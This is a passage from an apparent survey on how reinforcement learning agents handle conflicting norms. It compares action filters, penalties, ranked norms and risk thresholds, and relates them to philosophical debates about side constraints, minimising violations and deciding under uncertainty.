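Hatschka and colleagues tested the encoding as a replacement for the theorem prover in the Pac-Man filter. Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the original filter, a difference that could be due to chance. A second test placed a ban on eating the blue ghost on a higher level than two other norms. The first of these lower norms forbade eating the orange ghost until Pac-Man had eaten some ghost, and the second required him to stop for a move after eating one. He ate two blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games. When Neufeld had instead listed the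 ban on the blue ghost twice, the figures were two and 34. Levels are the sounder method, because enough violations of lesser norms can outweigh a violation of a duplicated norm, but not a violation of one on a higher level.

This filter, like the original, checks one step at a time. *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning* (Schmitt, 2025) continues this line of work by combining answer set programming with deontic logic and reinforcement learning.

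### Where the weights and ranks come from

None of these methods can determine how important a norm is. Neufeld and colleagues argue that designers are more likely to know which norms they want to prioritize than which weights would produce that behaviour. This is plausible for a handful of norms, but a complete ranking of twenty norms settles 190 pairs, and many of those comparisons may never have occurred to anyone. Neufeld and colleagues mention that their framework could be extended to some partial orders, which leave certain pairs unranked.

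Weights inferred from behaviour, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's other method, reflect the priorities of whoever was observed. Calculated penalties do not reflect how important a norm is. In the merchant's test with a sunset deadline, the higher-ranked norm had the smaller penalty, so ranking the norms by penalty would reverse their order.

People may also disagree about the ranking. In Jiminy, one of the systems π-NoCCHIO builds on, the stakeholders include the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. Alcaraz quotes the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's view that people who oppose each other over a decision are arguing about matters such as which rule applies, and have not made an error of logic or calculation. Arguments suit such disputes better than a single table of weights, but someone has to supply the arguments. The thesis therefore includes an algorithm that uses data to extract reasons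 for and against applying a norm.

A system can combine weighing with argumentation. In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues assign weights to reasons and use them to determine how strong each argument is. A designer can also treat the choice between weighing norms and obeying them strictly as a setting. In *Normative Profiles in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for a September 2026 conference, Alcaraz, Ceci and Bianculli show that changing an agent's parameters can move it between utilitarian behaviour, which weighs consequences, and deontological behaviour, which follows duties.

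### Whether anyone can inspect the trade-offs

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object to settling moral conflicts through rewards. They argue that a logical formula makes the trade-off more transparent, and that balancing rewards may become more arbitrary as the number of dilemmas grows. Each new penalty can upset the balance among the old ones, and someone reading the code cannot tell what a penalty of 120 was meant to achieve.

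In one example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds, and the shortest route passes over a playground. The reward for reaching the hospital stays unchanged, but the drone also has an obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. An algorithm adjusts the drone's policy step by step. Each step raises the probability of avoiding the playground if it is below 0.75, and otherwise raises the expected reward. The final policy has an expected reward of almost 120, compared with 142 for the policy that ignores the playground.

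The obligation is easy to read, but it also contains a numerical threshold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk the stakeholders will accept. In their experiment, a threshold of 0.75 lets the drone fly over the playground on one trip in four. Another version of the algorithm almost always avoided the playground, for an expected reward just below 110. The threshold therefore trades safety for about ten points of reward, much as a weight would. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also suggest combining the two aims with a linear weighting in future work. Their policy search takes a single obligation, so a designer with two that cannot both be met would still need a way to rank or weigh them.

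The objection is most convincing against penalties that designers tune by hand. Neufeld and colleagues similarly call their own earlier restraining bolts unwieldy for resolving conflicts. The objection is weaker against ordered bolts or weak constraints with levels, since anyone can read a ranking and dispute it. Ordered bolts also keep separate values for each norm, so a designer can see which violations an agent expects when it chooses an action. Explanations can help too, and *Normative Narrator* (2026) combines guiding a reinforcement learner with explaining it.

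A readable ranking does not prove that the trained agent follows it. Alcaraz doubts that anyone can reliably determine whether an opaque learned system favours certain norms in a conflict. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker, however, calculates whether an agent's optimal policy meets an obligation. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, each check took about 20 to 25 seconds. The check requires a model of the environment, but the underlying calculation works for any fixed policy, so a designer could also apply it to an agent trained with weights or penalties.

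## Minimising violations compared with never committing one

An action filter removes a forbidden action whenever a permitted one is available, regardless of what happens later. An agent that minimises its expected violations may take the forbidden action if this leads to fewer violations afterwards. The merchant did so on the map with four dangerous areas, where it chose to enter one area and so avoided two others. Neufeld counts this as an advantage. Many moral philosophers would disagree, at least about serious wrongs, and have argued about such trade-offs since the 1970s.

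### Side constraints and a "utilitarianism of rights"

Robert Nozick described the two attitudes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People who treat respect for rights as a goal try to minimise violations, and they will violate one person's rights if that prevents enough other violations. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights". A side constraint, by contrast, limits what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations.

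Suppose a mob will kill several innocent people unless a sheriff kills one innocent person to calm it. Under a utilitarianism of rights, he should kill that person. Course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* explain that Nozick sees no dilemma here, because the sheriff has a duty not to kill but no duty to prevent other people from killing. He may save the mob's victims if he can do so without violating a constraint.

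A constraint need not be absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions a theory that forbids killing one innocent person to save others unless the killing saves at least 1,000. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, says that even Nozick comes close to retracting his absolutism in a footnote.

Learners that put compliance strictly before reward combine the two approaches. Like a learner that must never commit a violation, they won't accept an extra violation for any amount of task reward. But they will commit one violation to avoid two, because they aim to minimise violations.

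### Why it might be wrong to commit one violation to prevent several

Samuel Scheffler asked in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) why, if violations are so bad, it should be wrong to commit one when that would prevent several that are just as bad.

Nozick answers that people, unlike things, give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan, and that constraints protect this capacity (Essential Scholars, 2022). Someone who kills one person to save five uses that person's life as a means to other people's ends.

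A critic can reply that the five also have lives to shape, so concern for this capacity seems to favour saving the greater number. A defender of constraints can answer that respecting people differs from maximising the number who are respected. If the sheriff may kill one person to save five, then anyone may be killed when that would save enough others. The constraint gives everyone a protected status, including the five, whom the mob wrongs. The critic may still ask why this status matters more than staying alive.

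*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick infers "entirely" from "to some extent". Even if the separateness of persons gives each person some protection against being used for others, it does not follow that the protection must hold whatever the consequences.

Another defence builds on Scheffler's view that people need not always sacrifice themselves for the best overall outcome. Some defenders of Nozick argue that this freedom means little if others may force the sacrifice on them. Scheffler can reply that a permission to refuse does not by itself forbid others to interfere, just as a chess player may refuse to give up a piece but the opponent may still take it.

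A third defence is that the sheriff is responsible for what he does, not for everything he could have prevented. This explains why he should not kill to stop the mob, but not why he should refuse to commit one violation to avoid committing several himself. If anything, someone who cares about their own conduct has a reason to keep their total low.

Suppose that telling a lie now is the only way to escape a situation in which you would certainly tell five equally wrong lies. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, holds that you still should not lie, because a constraint applies to each choice separately. He regards this refusal to trade one violation against others as a central feature of deontology, the family of moral theories that include constraints.

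### Whose violations the agent counts

Neufeld's expected non-compliance count adds up only the steps at which the agent's own state and action break a norm, not violations by others. A robot sheriff with the norm "do not kill an innocent person" would therefore refuse to kill to stop the mob, as Nozick recommends. But it would kill one person today if that were the only way to avoid killing two tomorrow. The penalised Pac-Man agent and the agents with restraining bolts count violations the same way, so none of them follows a full utilitarianism of rights.

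Whether the robot tries to minimise everyone's violations or only its own depends on how the designer words the norms. The cleaning robot's safety norm, "always, every human is free of injury", describes the state of the world, so the robot incurs a penalty for an injury no matter who causes it. It would injure one person to prevent two others from hurting each other. The norm "always, the robot injures nobody" would count only the robot's own acts. A designer can switch between these moral views, perhaps without noticing, by changing the grammatical subject of the norm.

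These agents also differ from Tarsney's liar, who could refuse to tell the five later lies. An agent's violation values assume that it will act as compliantly as possible from the next step on. If those values are correct, it violates a norm now only to prevent later violations that it could not avoid by behaving better later. This makes the trade easier to defend. If the values are inaccurate, however, an agent may break a norm to prevent violations that would never have happened.

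Committing one violation to prevent more later also seems more acceptable for some norms than for others. Few people would object if a car crossed a solid line once to avoid a one-way street where it would have to trespass and then reverse illegally. Traffic rules mostly exist to achieve a result, and fewer violations usually help achieve it. But if each violation harms a particular person, the person harmed today can object that they gain nothing when two strangers are spared tomorrow.

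### One violation now or two in 30 steps

Suppose an agent can either commit one violation now and none later, or comply now and face two unavoidable violations 30 steps from now. Neither Neufeld nor Nozick works through this example. The arithmetic in this comparison illustrates how discounting affects the choice.

One violation now costs 1, and two violations after 30 steps cost 2 · γ³⁰, by the same calculation as for the merchant's route.

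| γ | One violation now | Two violations in 30 steps | Agent that minimises violations | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.08 | Complies now | Complies now |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.43 | Complies now | Complies now |
| 0.98 | 1 | 1.09 | Violates now | Complies now |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.48 | Violates now | Complies now |

The minimising agent changes its choice at a discount factor of about 0.977. If its penalty records only whether a step contains a violation, the two later violations must fall on separate steps to count as two. Moving one of them to step 31 lowers the figures in the table by at most 5%.

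At γ = 0.95, the agent complies now, as Nozick would want, but only because the two later violations are far away. If they were 10 steps away, their discounted total would be 1.20, and the agent would violate the norm now. The filter complies now in every row because it checks only the present step, and it then has to commit two violations later.

Heavy discounting can turn the minimising agent into a filter, which never violates a norm when it can comply. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The worst possible future has a violation at every later step, which gives a total discounted penalty of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ). This sum is below 1 whenever γ is below 0.5, so a violation now is always worse than any later violations that complying could lead to. At γ = 0.99 the sum is 99, so the agent may violate a norm now to prevent violations later.

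The example assumes that the agent has only one chance to commit the violation. If the chance remained open, an agent with any of these discount factors would put the violation off until the last possible step, since later violations count for less. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 29 counts as 0.75 instead of 1.

### Small risks under a strict ranking

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows which actions lead to violations, but usually it knows only how likely each action is to lead to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model of absolute constraints that amounts to lexicographic choice, with a violation value of −1 for an act that breaks a constraint and 0 for any other.

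The encyclopedia calls the result "implausibly fanatical", because any reduction in the chance of a violation outweighs everything else. Most people think it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport, despite the small risk of killing a pedestrian. An agent that ranks "do not kill" strictly above its task would stay at home, like the self-driving car that never leaves the garage. Neufeld acknowledges a related limitation of the 2024 method, which cannot handle a task so important that the agent must pursue it despite violations.

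Huemer considers three policies for an absolutist who is unsure whether an act would break a constraint.

- Zero tolerance forbids the act if there is any chance of a violation. Since almost any act could break some forgotten promise, an absolute duty to keep promises would then forbid almost everything.
- Maximal tolerance forbids the act only if the violation is certain. Hardly anything is certain, so the constraint would hardly ever apply.
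- A threshold forbids the act if the chance of a violation exceeds some limit, such as 5%.

The Pac-Man filter forbids any move that could result in eating a ghost at the next step, however small the chance, but it doesn't check for risks beyond that step.

One way to keep zero tolerance is to limit the constraint to things the agent can be sure of. Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm and allow harm that is a foreseen side effect. They assume that people know their own intentions. Huemer replies that someone can intentionally harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent, so the agent can still be unsure whether an act violates the constraint.

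A designer can do something similar by writing norms about the agent's actions instead of their outcomes. A car can keep to a speed limit with near certainty, but it cannot avoid hurting people with the same certainty. A strict ranking is therefore more practical for "do not exceed 50 km/h" than for "do not injure anyone", although a car that keeps to the speed limit can still injure someone.

### Two acceptable risks that are unacceptable together

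A threshold, such as the one in thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, lets the agent accept small risks, but its value may be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this worry with the question of why a limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2%.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a deeper problem. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting that skier. Your moral theory permits killing someone who is deliberately attacking others but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them innocently. You do not know which of these either skier is doing.

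Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible, whether or not you fire the other. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, or 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden.

A learning agent can run into the same problem. For example, a car might have two shortcuts on its route, each with a 4% chance of a violation, and a violation threshold of −0.05. Ignoring discounting, the first shortcut has a violation value of −0.04, because ordinary Q-learning calculates this value as if the car will take the safest road afterwards. This is within the threshold, so the car takes the shortcut for its task reward. The second shortcut also has a value of −0.04, so the car takes it too. The whole journey has a 7.84% chance of at least one violation, even though no single decision exceeded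 the threshold. This is an example of how the Bellman equation fails for thresholded objectives.

### Keeping a risk budget

An obvious remedy is to apply the limit to the whole series of acts, so that the first shortcut uses up most of the car's allowance. The description of the car's state would then have to include the risks it has already taken.

Huemer objects that this makes the right choice depend on irrelevant history. Suppose a jury may convict only if the total chance that it has ever punished an innocent person is at most 5%. A new jury could convict a defendant who is 95% likely to be guilty, but a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99% certainty. The two juries could therefore reach different verdicts on equally strong evidence.

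Any fixed budget also runs out over a long working life. With a limit of 5%, an agent could take only 51 independent risks of 0.1% each. A designer could reset the budget after every journey, but would then have to explain why two short journeys should allow more risk than one long one.

### Limits for each person, or for each choice

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold by applying it to each person separately. They argue that the constraint exists for the sake of the individual who might be harmed. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly killed, so on their view you may shoot both.

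This solves the skier case, but the problem returns if two 4% risks fall on the same person. Huemer also describes a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways, under a 10% limit on the risk to each person. The rule forbids shooting the enemy leader's brother, which carries a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent man. Launching a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, is certain to kill a million innocent people, but the rule permits it because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

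Tarsney instead applies the limit to each choice and denies that a series of choices must pass its own test. If you can shoot the skiers separately, you face two choices, even if you decide to kill both with one bullet. But if the only possible shot would hit both, you face a single choice with a 7.84% risk, which the limit forbids. Tarsney admits it is very counterintuitive that the answer depends on whether you could have shot them separately, but he accepts this because he finds the alternatives even less plausible. Applying the limit to each choice would also let an agent that chooses one action at a time take a thousand separate 1% risks, which together make a violation almost certain.

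Tarsney also tries to show that a limit need not be arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting 5. Keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If the chance that you promised is 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some of them, so you should paint. At 49%, the game is more likely than painting to be worth at least 20, and this argument no longer rules out going.

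The resulting limit of 50% seems far too lax for grave wrongs. Tarsney himself doubts that a judge may ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. The argument also does not apply to agents that receive only penalties. It relies on a kept promise being worth more than any ordinary good, but these agents score 0 for compliance, whether or not they had a duty.

### Finite weights

Huemer's own solution is to give up strict priority. If a violation that is certain to happen has a finite weight W, a chance p of one has the weight p · W. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 1,000 points and each shortcut has a 4% risk of one. The expected penalty is then 40 points for each shortcut and 80 for both. If each shortcut gains the car more than 40 points, taking both gains it more than 80. The paradox disappears because expected numbers of violations add up exactly, so two risks that are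 acceptable separately are always acceptable together.

Absolutists will say that this gives up their view, since a large enough reward could now justify a violation that is certain to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way to avoid this by capping the value of everything else. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, no number of lives saved could justify a killing that is certain to happen. Saving lives could justify at most a 10% risk of killing an innocent person.

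Many learning agents already have such a ceiling, because their total discounted task reward is limited. If an agent can earn between 0 and 100 points and each violation subtracts 1,000, it will never accept more than 0.1 expected discounted violations when full compliance is possible. The weight thus limits how much risk the agent will accept over the whole run. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose a weight large enough to reproduce the strict order, so the agent is again extremely averse to small risks. A designer who wants the agent to accept some risk has to choose a smaller weight, and that choice is as open to dispute as the choice of a threshold.

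### Using a filter and a penalty together

The filter is better suited to norms that nobody should break to get a better total, and its results don't depend on the discount factor. The penalty is better at avoiding violations several steps ahead and at choosing between courses of action that all involve violations.

The two methods complement each other when full compliance is possible. In the larger Pac-Man maze, for example, agents that used both methods ate the fewest ghosts.

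If an agent must commit either one violation now or two later, minimising violations means committing the one now, but a filter would block it. An agent with both methods therefore complies now and commits two violations later, because the filter acts last. The designer has given the constraint priority over minimising violations, even if they added the filter only to catch mistakes.

Adding the filter after training can lead to more violations. Suppose a car has learned to head for a junction where it can cross a solid line once and avoid two later violations. The filter blocks the crossing, so the car commits both later violations, although before the junction it might have been able to take another route with only one violation. Training with the filter on, as Neufeld did in the small Pac-Man maze, would let the car learn to take that route.

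The combination also leaves open how much risk to accept. Barrington (2022) proposes "Filtered Maximization" in *Deontological decision theory*. An agent first rules out acts whose expected "duty value" is too low, then maximises expected value among the rest. This resembles lexicographic choice with a threshold, and someone still has to decide what counts as too low. A designer could also apply the filter only to norms that protect individuals from serious harm and use penalties for the rest. The car could then cross a solid line to avoid two later traffic violations, but it could not run someone over to avoid two later deaths.
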